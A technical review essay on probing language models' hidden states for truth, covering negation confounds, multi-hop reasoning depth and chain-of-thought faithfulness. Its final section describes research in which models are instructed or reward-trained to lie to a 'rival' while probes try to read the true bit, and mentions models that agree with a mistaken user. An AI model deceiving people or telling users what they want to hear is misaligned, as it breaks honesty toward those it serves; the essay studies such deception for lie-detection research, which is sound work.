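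A better test would train one probe on equal numbers of plain and negated claims, so that neither matching names nor the word "not" would predict the label on its own. As with Jayabahu's secret bit, a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the two cues. Poulis and colleagues don't report a layer-by-layer curve for such a probe, and it could start to succeed before layer 12.

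A probe trained only on negated claims can still rely on a surface cue, by labeling a claim true when the names in it don't belong together. This may be why probes trained and tested on negated city claims are also accurate in fairly early layers.

Whether matching names count as a surface cue depends on how the model matches them. If it first retrieves the city's country, it is making the comparison that the first view describes, and "not" requires one more step. If it only registers that two words often occur together, it has not assessed the claim. The second explanation seems more likely at layer 4, since studies have reported that retrieval ends in the early-to-middle layers. Bürger and colleagues also found that only the general direction separates true from false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", as one would expect if the polarity-dependent direction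 mainly reflects associations between names.

Negation can't show whether a model retrieves a fact or relies on an association between names, because both give the same answer for Paris and France. Claims like "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could separate the two, since the names are closely associated but the claim is false.

### Asking the model for a verdict

A model may not assess whether a statement is true unless the prompt asks it to. Poulis and colleagues therefore compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple, negated and two-part claims about cities, the truth directions with and without the question were nearly perpendicular. The directions were similar across different wordings of the question.

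Control experiments suggest that the question only partly causes the change in direction. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question left the direction close to that for bare statements. When "Answer:" stayed but the question was replaced with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright.", the direction still changed, though less. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. So the large change seems to require a position where the model is about to reply.

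The question itself affects how well probes transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks without a question and 1.0 with one. For two-step sums, transfer was weak without the question and reached 0.96 with it. The nonsense prompt did not produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, however, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on the counting tasks.

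A probe may transfer well between sums and cities because the question makes the model assess truth more uniformly. Alternatively, the state after "Answer:" may already favour a word like "yes" or "no", which would be the same for both topics, so the probe could transfer well by detecting the upcoming reply. These results can't distinguish the two explanations without data on the models' replies.

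The right angles may also exaggerate the change. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* points out that hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions, under 100 out of 8,192 in its data for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining directions and still classify statements alike. The paper therefore weights the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

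$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

In an invented example, two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.80, which makes the probes look opposed. Weighting each axis by its variance gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, which reflects how similarly the probes would score real states. The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

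Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine, but some of the change is real. Probes trained on bare city claims also became much less accurate at certain layers when the prompt contained the question. The question also delayed the onset for some tasks, most clearly for counting in a list of two cities. An onset measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

### Adding a premise

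A model judging a claim should take relevant information into account and ignore the rest. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by placing premises before a claim. In one item, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premise is that December is during winter there.

A logistic regression probe trained on claims without premises and read at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B gave an average probability of "true" of 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. But replacing the premise with random characters moved the probe's score about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise had 0.90 times the effect of the real one. Training the probe with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters and reduced that of unrelated premises, but did not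 remove either.

Researchers found no layer at which a probe in this model beat chance while ignoring the premise. This counts against a simple sequence in which the model first classifies a claim as true or false from stored knowledge, then adjusts for context in later layers. It doesn't rule out that sequence, since the early and adjusted classifications could lie along different directions.

The premise's own truth value also seems to matter. Schouten and colleagues shifted the states of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, which lowered the probability of claims that followed from them by up to about ten percentage points. They measured that probability with the same probe direction rather than from the model's output, so the experiment shows that the direction affects later states but doesn't show that it affects the model's answer.

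### Rewording the claim

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues changed how statements were written while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged clauses in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have."), and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered set, so a low score could not simply mean that a probe trained on normal text had failed on altered text.

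On simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation changes and unusual word order lowered their scores roughly in line with the increase in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Translation lowered the scores even more, although it did not measurably raise perplexity. The decline appeared across four model families and was not limited to small models, since it was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B and almost flat in Gemma-3 4B.

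Haller and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge depends on familiar wording. Typos are an ambiguous test of this, since a misspelt city name may prevent the model from recognising the city. The probe would then fail even if it had detected a genuine judgement before the typos were added. The models' own true-or-false answers also got worse, which fits this explanation. The decline was no smaller on questions the model had answered correctly, but it had answered those questions in their original wording.

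In contrast, negation did not hurt the non-linear probe's performance. Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent negated statements robustly. But they retrained the probe on negated statements, so it could again have learned to detect mismatched names and reverse the label.

The main limitation for timing is that the reported results cover only the best layer for each probe, so they can't show whether early signals are more fragile than later ones.

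### Several kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* shows why a probe's failure to transfer from one subject to another doesn't mean the model lacks a general representation of truth. It tests five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

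The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe that detected only literal truth should rank this second set backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The near-chance score therefore suggests that the instruction changed the signal as well as the label.

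A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. So at least one direction works across these cases, even though training on most single datasets doesn't find it. But after the researchers removed the most general directions, they could still find others that classified one kind of statement accurately and were close to chance on the rest. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect on one dataset and still use a direction that works poorly on other kinds of statement.

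### Claims that are neither true nor false

A two-way probe has to place every statement on a scale from false to true, even if the model knows nothing about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class, "neither", with examples that use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

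Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false, even when a statistical procedure allowed them to abstain. If the probes measured only whether a stated fact matched a recalled one, these statements should score near the boundary between true and false, because the model has no fact to recall. The confident scores suggest that the probes also respond to something else.

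Some probes also gave confident scores at words such as "the" and "city", before the statement was complete. This is weaker evidence because the probes were trained on final tokens and may produce arbitrary scores elsewhere.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate linear classifiers for true, false and neither. These performed better, and the directions for true and false were not exact opposites. The model may therefore start to represent "not true" and "false" at different layers, though the study reports only the best layers. The "neither" class may also have a surface cue, because "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string as well as an unknown city. Testing real but very obscure places would help separate the two.

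### When a more robust signal appears

Defenders of truth probes can reply that a signal which survives negation, rewording and a change of topic is much better evidence of truth than a high score on one set of sentences. A surface cue would have to track truth through all of those changes. This is a good reply, but it concedes that the first accurate layer is the wrong one to report. The more demanding tests give later depths:

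| Result | Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe classifies new plain city claims almost perfectly | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Same probe stops reversing negated claims | Llama-3.1-8B | After 10 of 32 | Above 31% |
| True and false statements are furthest apart across several topics | LLaMA3-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Best layer for transfer between kinds of truth | Llama-3.3-70B | 33 of 80 | 41% |
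| General direction clearly exceeds the polarity-dependent one | Llama-3.1-8B | By 16 of 32 | 50% |

The third and fourth rows report the best layers rather than onsets, so general signals may appear earlier in those models. Still, the evidence suggests that for recalled claims, a general signal appears roughly a third to a half of the way up the layers. That range fits the first view better than the near-perfect score at layer 4 does.

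None of these results includes a rewording test. Jayabahu's inferred bit transferred to new templates, but only about two-thirds of the way through the model, and that was with a different task and model. A common misconception could also pass all three tests, because a model may treat it as true in any wording. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate a model's own assessment from what people commonly believe.

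### Controls for an onset claim

Several controls would make it harder for a surface cue to produce an early onset:

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of plain and negated claims in training and testing | Detecting matching names or the word "not" |
| False claims with familiar pairs and true claims with unfamiliar ones | Detecting words that often occur together |
| Test claims on new topics and in new wording | Learning one subject or sentence template |
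| A classifier that sees only the words | Predicting the label without the model |
| Irrelevant sentences before the claim | Reacting to context that has no bearing on truth |
| Invented names and real but obscure ones | Treating missing knowledge as falsehood |
| The same claims with and without a question | Confusing the truth value with the upcoming reply |

Researchers could then define the onset by the worst result instead of the best. With $A_k(\ell)$ as the AUROC at layer $\ell$ on test set $k$, and $c$ as the threshold, the robust onset is

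$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : A_k(\ell) \geq c \text{ for every } k\}$$

At a threshold of 0.90, the plain-city probe in Llama-3.1-8B reaches its onset by layer 4 on plain claims alone. Adding negated claims moves the robust onset beyond layer 10. If a probe fails one of the tests, researchers should also train a probe on a mixture of all the sets before concluding that the layer contains no general truth signal.

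## Whether a multi-step check can finish within one forward pass

A robust onset exists only if the model reaches a truth value in some layer. It probably does for a recalled claim, as long as it has stored the fact. This is less certain for an inferred claim, because a model has the same number of layers for every input. A 32-layer model has 32 rounds of processing for both "7 = 7." and a ten-step deduction. If the expected answer forms in a layer after the one that compares it with the claim, the pass can end without the model reaching a truth value.

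A probe in the middle layers scores low whether the model reaches a verdict late or never reaches one. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by finding where the intermediate result appears, or by inserting that result into the lower layers and checking whether the model then answers correctly.

### A comparison that comes before the sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models simple word problems with worked solutions and asked whether the reasoning was valid. In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The correct solution is "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Some faulty solutions had a wrong number only in the sum or only in the last sentence. The hardest ones had the same wrong number in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

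A model scored only if it rejected the faulty solution and also accepted the correct version, so random guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places | Layers of the heads that compare the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61 | 12 | 12–13 of 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99 | 3 | 13 of 28 |
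| Llama-3.2-3B | 88 | 12 | 4–10 of 28 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90 | 41 | 10–16 of 32 |

The models can do the arithmetic. When the text stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four gave the right result every time.

To find the parts responsible, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated the effect of every connection between components, using an approximation of activation patching. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' preference between "valid" and "invalid". Most of these were in the middle layers, at the position of the number in the last sentence. They involved attention heads called consistency heads, which attend strongly from the digits of this number to the digits of the written sum when the two match.

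Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which splits numbers into single digits, processes the solution with two 16s roughly as follows. Up to layer 11, a linear probe can't recover the correct result, 13, from the states over the sum. In layers 12 and 13, the consistency heads over the second 16 attend to the first and match 1 with 1 and 6 with 6. A probe can recover the 13 over the written sum only in the higher layers, which also contain most of the connections that matter for calculating 5 + 8. The correct result is available by layer 22, about nine layers after the comparison. At the end of the prompt, the last layers turn the comparison's outcome into "valid".

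The heads in layer 12 couldn't have used the 13 because it wasn't there yet. A head in layers 23 to 28 could still fetch the 13 and compare it with the 16, but the low scores suggest this rarely happens.

Two interventions support this account. In the first, the researchers recorded the attention patterns of six consistency heads while the model read a solution with an error only in the sum, then inserted those patterns while it read a solution with two matching errors. The model then detected many more of the errors. But the researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1, so the result shows that these heads can change the verdict, but not how much they normally contribute.

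In the second intervention, the researchers gave the lower layers the missing result by adding the layer-22 state over the first digit of the written sum to the layer-1 state over the second digit. Over the first digit, "1", the model's task is to predict the next digit, so a late state there should contain a "3". Adding that state to the one over the "6" puts the correct digit and the written digit at the same position before the consistency heads operate.

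On solutions with two matching errors, the paper reports an accuracy improvement of "around 81%" without specifying whether these are percentage points. A relative improvement of 81% would raise the score from 12% to only 22%. An improvement of 81 points would raise it to about 93%, which fits much better with the paper's statement that the intervention effectively closed the gap. Accuracy on errors in the sum alone hardly fell.

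So this model never produced the correct verdict, even late in the pass, though its existing weights could do so once the sum arrived early enough. Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly after a similar intervention. Phi-3-Mini fits the timing explanation well, since the correct sum is partly readable in its middle layers and it catches the most matching errors. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the sum is also partly readable in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which catches the fewest.

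The task may also encourage a shortcut, since a model can catch an error in only one copy of the result by comparing the two copies. When a statement contains one sum and gives the result only once, as in the tests by Poulis and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B separates true statements from false ones by layer 25. The validation gap therefore shows that a check can fail to finish in one pass, but not that sums in general can't be checked in one pass.

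### Chained recall

The same problem can arise when a model has to chain recalled facts. To check "The capital of the country where Usain Bolt was born is Kingston" from memory, a model has to get from Bolt to Jamaica and from Jamaica to Kingston. The claim never mentions Jamaica, which is called the bridge entity. If the model takes the steps in order, it can look up the capital only in a layer above the one where it found the country.

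In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found this order in six Llama and Pythia models. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They left out prompts that a model could complete without the song title or without the word "performer". To read a hidden state, they inserted it into a second prompt that made the model describe it, much as Bronzini and colleagues did.

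In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at the song title in layer 9 on average, and the answer at the last token in layer 13 or 14. The method found the bridge in only 46% of cases and the answer in 74%, so these averages leave out many prompts.

They also collected prompts that a model got wrong even though it could answer each of the two questions separately. On these prompts, the bridge appeared around layer 12 in Llama 3 8B, and the answer, when the method found it, appeared around layer 17. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second lookup happens in upper layers that may not contain the necessary fact. Not every model showed this delay in the bridge, which appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

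Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with back-patching. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back at the same token in an earlier layer, and ran the model from there, which gave it a second chance to use the lower layers. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs. The percentages are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many failures extra layers could fix.

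An experiment on a model trained from scratch shows why upper layers might lack a fact that the model has learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on thousands of invented facts, but used only some of them in two-step training questions. The model could then answer new two-step questions if the second fact was one of those used this way. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

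The reason seems to be that the upper layers never learned the lookup that the second step requires. When a question needs only one fact, the model has found the answer by layer 5. The remaining layers only convert it into output, by a nearly linear operation, so they don't have to learn the fact. In a two-step question, layer 5 contains only the bridge (the intermediate answer), so the upper layers would have to do the second lookup.

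Zhang and colleagues then gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four and passed each question through the model twice. The model could now answer all types of two-step questions, presumably because the second step could use the weights that stored the facts. The model was tiny and trained on artificial data, and most facts appear in many more contexts in a large model's training data. But the result shows how a model can store both facts and still be unable to combine them.

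### Later steps that become readable first

The 2024 results suggest that the bridge appears in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that this order holds for two-step questions but not reliably for longer ones. The final answer to a three-step question can become readable at the last token well before the intermediate entities do.

That comparison exaggerates the inversion, because the model may already have found those entities at an earlier token. A fairer one uses the intermediate entities over the subject's name, where the chain starts, and the final answer over the last token. These are the average first layers at which each became readable, for questions answered correctly:

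| Model | Steps | Intermediate entities, in order | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1, 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6, 5.6, 4.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 3.6, 5.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 5.4, 3.6, 8.2 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the final answer to a three-step question is readable at an earlier layer than the second intermediate entity. With four steps, it is readable before the first two intermediate entities. This reversed order nearly disappears in the same comparison for GPT-J, an older model. Readings from such early layers are also noisy, although the four-step result in Llama 3 remained after the paper's filtering.

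The paper's explanation is that early layers recall many things associated with the words so far, including entities from later steps, and attention in deeper layers selects among them. In the question about Bolt, the name and the word "capital" might suggest Kingston before the model has identified Jamaica.

The paper tested whether the models use these early associations by corrupting hidden states one at a time and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early states at the last tokens had a larger effect than corrupting those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, corrupting early states at the last tokens had a much smaller effect than corrupting those at the subject. So Llama 3, which showed the clearest inversion, seems to depend less on the early answer, which may be readable without being used much.

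This makes it harder to infer the number of reasoning steps from depth. If a conclusion is readable at layer 5, the model may have completed the steps in a few layers, or it may have guessed correctly from associations. A false claim like the one about Sydney and Australia could again distinguish the two. For example, "The capital of the country where Emma Watson was born is London." is false because the actress was born in Paris, though her name is closely associated with Britain.

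Knowing the individual facts is often not enough to answer a question that combines them. Among questions for which Llama 3 8B answered every step correctly, it failed 41% of those with two steps and 59% of those with three or four.

The problem remains even when the prompt supplies the facts and the model doesn't have to find them in its weights. The two-step questions in *Physics of Language Models* came with all the necessary facts: three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Most models still scored near chance. Several designs with recurrent components, which might seem suited to repeated steps, didn't solve the problem either.

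### Deduction and the number of layers

If a check fails because it runs out of layers, a deeper model should be able to finish it. Vompa and Tammet (2026) tested this in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* with models of 8 to 128 layers. Each problem gave the model facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a query to classify as provable or not.

They measured a problem's difficulty by its depth, the number of rounds of deduction needed to solve it. Suppose A and B are facts and the rules are "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D". The first round gives C and the second gives D, so the problem of proving D has a depth of 2. The training problems had depths of up to 6.

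Random problems of this kind contain shortcuts. For instance, a query that appears in many rules is more likely to be provable. Vompa and Tammet therefore added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which cut the correlation between the query's frequency and the correct answer from 0.43 to 0.08.

Models with eight layers did worse when they answered directly than when they wrote out a proof first. With 128 layers, the two methods did equally well on problems no deeper than those in training, but writing out a proof first still worked better on deeper problems.

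The intermediate conclusions also became easier to read in deeper models, where a probe more accurately classified the proposition at each token as provable or not. In the small example, this means that C becomes readable as well as D, as one would expect if the model derives the conclusion in steps. This is evidence against the idea that deeper models just guess better.

Vompa and Tammet found that their training method worked well only if the model had at least as many layers as the proof had rounds. But an eight-layer model still fell short on six-round proofs. One layer per round therefore appears to be a minimum and a poor guide to how many layers a model will need in practice.

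Their models had advantages that ordinary language models lack. Every token in the problem could attend to every other, and extra input vectors marked which tokens were facts, rules or conclusions. The models also trained on written proofs as well as direct answers. The experiment shows that a sufficiently deep model can learn to finish such checks in a single pass, but ordinary training may not teach it to do so.

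In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how four ordinary models with 7 to 14 billion parameters handle simpler logic. A typical prompt gives the facts "A is True, B is False", then the expression "C = (not A or not B)", then the query "C is". In two-step problems, the model has to derive one intermediate value first.

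At each layer, the researchers replaced the activations over one part of the prompt with an average and measured the effect on the answer. Replacing the activations over the facts had the most effect in early layers, those over the expression in middle layers, and those over the query in late layers. In two-step problems, the late stage spanned more layers, but the order was the same.

Part of the order follows from how such models work, since the answer comes from the state over the last token of the query and no other state can affect it in the final layer. In the middle layers, truth values move from the tokens that state them to tokens that refer to the same variable. On hard two-step problems, the facts still affect the answer in late layers. So the models seem to go back to the premises partway through, rather than read them once and pass a single result to later layers.

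When the prompt put the expression before the facts, the three stages kept their order but occupied a narrower range of layers, so the order doesn't just follow the layout of the prompt. However, Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems with opposite answers where the model answered both correctly. Independent guessing would achieve this for 25% of pairs. The two Qwen3 models achieved it for about 75%, Llama-3.1-8B for 38% and Mistral-7B for 35%, so many of the cases analysed for Llama and Mistral could be lucky guesses.

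### Written steps as extra depth

A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a check over several passes. Once it has written "37 + 15 = 52", the 52 that formed in the upper layers goes back in at the bottom as text, much as back-patching returns a vector from a later layer to an earlier one. The next pass can then use all its layers to subtract 4 and compare the result with the proposed answer.

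A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its verdict can therefore run up to $L(T+1)$ layers in sequence, instead of $L$. For 32 layers and 20 tokens, that is 672 instead of 32. Taking several steps within a pass still helps. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can do two reasoning steps for each one it writes could reason twice as deeply while writing the same number of steps.

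*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) includes some artificial puzzles that models seem unable to solve without writing out their reasoning. The model has to follow a chain of rules to choose among several candidates. Llama-3.1-8B was right 18% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is chance, and 51% of the time after writing out its reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B reached 99% with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of its prompt could identify the eventual answer in only 18% of cases, also chance, so the probe detected no trace of the answer in the first pass.

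Fu and colleagues followed a judgement as it settled across written tokens, in Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems. The model first wrote a solution. They then gave it increasingly long parts of that solution and asked "Can you solve this problem correctly?", scoring the reply as

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

When little of the solution was available, the scores were close together. As the text grew, scores moved towards 1 for problems that ended in "yes" and towards 0 for those that ended in "no". Fu and colleagues grouped the problems by the model's final reply, so the groups had to differ at the end, and the gradual separation is the informative result. The score also measures the model's prediction of whether it will solve the problem, which can differ from whether its solution is correct.

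### When the answer becomes readable in written reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* studies two models far larger than most in this field, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Its probes use all the tokens written so far and learn which ones to weight most heavily. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote.

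So the difference between recall and inference that other studies look for across layers also appears across tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate inference, though, because the science questions are harder in other ways and may require more obscure knowledge. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

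The online article *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports a much later onset for Gemma-3-27B. When probes were used to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult exam questions, their accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of the reasoning, which averaged 260 tokens, and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10.

The type of probe could explain much of this difference. The probes for Gemma read one token at a time. *Reasoning Theater* also tried linear probes on single tokens, and they performed near chance even where probes on the whole text succeeded. So an answer could be available to the model from earlier tokens before any single state contains it in a form that a probe can read.

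A successful probe can also mislead, because the model's state just before a name must contain whatever the model needs to write that name. Han and colleagues separated this signal from the final answer by training two probes at the same positions, just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the upcoming name in 97% of cases (chance was 23%), while the other identified the final answer in 22% (chance was 19%).

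The probe could read the final answer reliably only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after, a faster drop than we should expect if the model had settled on a verdict.

The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B on exam questions. A probe that read all the reasoning so far recovered the final answer better than the next candidate to appear. The model, task and probe all differed from the first experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. But this second set-up is close to that of *Reasoning Theater*, so its results make it less likely that the early answers found in that paper were only words the model was about to write.

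An answer that is readable early may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* stopped a model's written calculations at successive points and asked for the answer directly. It counted the model as committed from the first point where the answer was correct and stayed correct at every later point. The model usually committed only near the end of the calculation, even though probes could read parts of it earlier.

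In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for the point after which further text stops affecting the answer. They introduced an error into one step, removed everything after it, and measured how much the correct answer's lead shrank. It shrank most when the error came 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, at about the fifth of six steps in school maths problems. Errors in later steps had little effect, presumably because the earlier text already contained enough to determine the answer.

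Some models don't need the reasoning steps they write. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of a set of multi-step logic questions correctly, and introducing errors into its written reasoning increased the correct answer's lead on average. The model may have completed the deduction within its forward passes or found a shortcut in the questions. On a task about nested brackets, the same model failed every time, although a probe recovered the number of open brackets from its hidden states with 82% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had the information it needed but failed to use it to answer.

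## Whether later layers can override a truth already present

A model can determine whether a claim is true, hold the result in a form that a probe can read, and still output the opposite. This may happen when it follows an instruction to lie or agrees with a user who is wrong. Later layers might erase the truth value, add a stronger signal for another answer, or use the truth value to work out what the false answer should be. A probe that succeeds in the middle layers and fails near the end is compatible with all three.

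### Early evidence from the middle layers

The idea that middle layers can track truth better than final ones goes back at least to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Its method finds a truth direction without labels by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to about 1. In T5 and UnifiedQA, the method worked better on hidden states from the middle layers than on those from the final layers, which suggests that the middle states depend less on what the model is about to output.

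In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this with models they had trained to make mistakes. The models answered correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made a systematic error if it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model had to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. Middle-layer probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's. Later-layer probes sometimes matched the model's false output instead.

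Those later layers still contained the truth. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on Bob's prompts with the correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.86 at the final layer, compared with 0.87 for Alice's. The model also has to compute the correct sum to recognise some of the errors, such as a sum whose first digit is one too high.

They also noticed that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same on those prompts.

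### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu built the secret-bit game around this ambiguity. In its main version, the system prompt states the bit, and the model should tell an ally the bit and a rival its opposite. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes at random between trials, so no letter always stands for 1. Here is one pair of trials:

| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The access flag is currently set to 1. | The access flag is currently set to 1. |
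| Code | L for 0, K for 1 | L for 0, K for 1 |
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

Some models were simply instructed to deceive rivals, while others were trained to do so with reinforcement learning. In training, a truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point, a false answer to a rival earned 1.5, and the wrong kind of answer lost 1 or 2 points. After this training, Gemma-2-9B answered falsely in every trial with a rival and truthfully in at least 99.8% of trials with an ally.

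Jayabahu then trained two probes at each layer to read the true bit from the last token of the prompt. One was trained only on ally trials and the other on both ally and rival trials. On new rival trials, the ally-trained probe worked in the middle layers, but its AUROC at the final layer averaged 0.006 over three training runs. In one run, its AUROC fell to 0.35 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.01 at layer 27. The probe trained on both kinds of trial, which reads the stated bit perfectly from layer 4, still scored 1.000 at the final layer.

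The ally-trained probe can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, because the two labels are identical on every trial it has seen. Training it to predict one is exactly the same calculation as training it to predict the other. On rival trials, however, the labels are opposites. Let $s_1$ be its score on a random rival trial with a true bit of 1, and $s_0$ its score on one with a true bit of 0. The prescribed answer is 1 when the true bit is 0, so, counting ties as half,

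$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) = 1 - P(s_1 > s_0) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Suppose two trials with a bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.8. The trial with a bit of 1 scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. In the same way, an AUROC of 0.006 for truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

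### How a score can invert while the truth stays put

The inversion doesn't require any loss of truth. It can arise in the same way as the reversal on negated claims, with the prescribed answer in place of the polarity-dependent direction. In this invented example, the truth component of a hidden state has size 1 at every layer, while an answer component at right angles to it grows from 0 to 2. Each is positive for 1 and negative for 0. A difference-of-averages probe trained on ally trials points along their sum:

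| Layer | Size of truth component | Size of answer component | Score, ally with bit 1 | Score, rival with bit 1 | Score, rival with bit 0 | AUROC for truth on rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Later | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final | 1 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 3 | 0 |

If the training set has equal numbers of ally and rival trials, the answer component averages out, so the probe points only along the truth component and works at every layer.

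In the reward-trained Gemma, the cosine between Jayabahu's two probe directions was at least 0.95 up to layer 16 but only 0.53 at the final layer. If the second probe had just reversed the sign of the first, the cosine would be close to −1.

The ambiguity makes an inversion possible but doesn't guarantee one. Two other models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Although the prescribed answer was the opposite of the truth, their ally-trained probes scored 0.82 and 0.97 for truth at the final layer. The inversion may therefore depend on the model computing the reversed answer.

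The probe's score also doesn't simply follow the rate of false answers. During reinforcement learning, one Llama model answered falsely on 53% of rival trials while its ally-trained probe still had a perfect score. In three training runs, the score first dropped when the rate of false answers was between 94% and 99%.

Retraining a probe for each prompt can also create an apparent inversion. Jayabahu gave the same Llama model differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a newly trained probe scored 0.08 on rival trials, while a probe carried over from another wording scored 0.99 on the same trials. Both probes were perfectly accurate on ally trials.

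### What the second probe can establish

The game's main limitation is that the prompt contains the bit. A perfect score at the final layer may mean only that the model still holds a copy of its input, not that it has kept a judgment it made. The version in which the model must infer the bit would largely avoid this problem, but no model tested on it reliably deceived its rivals.

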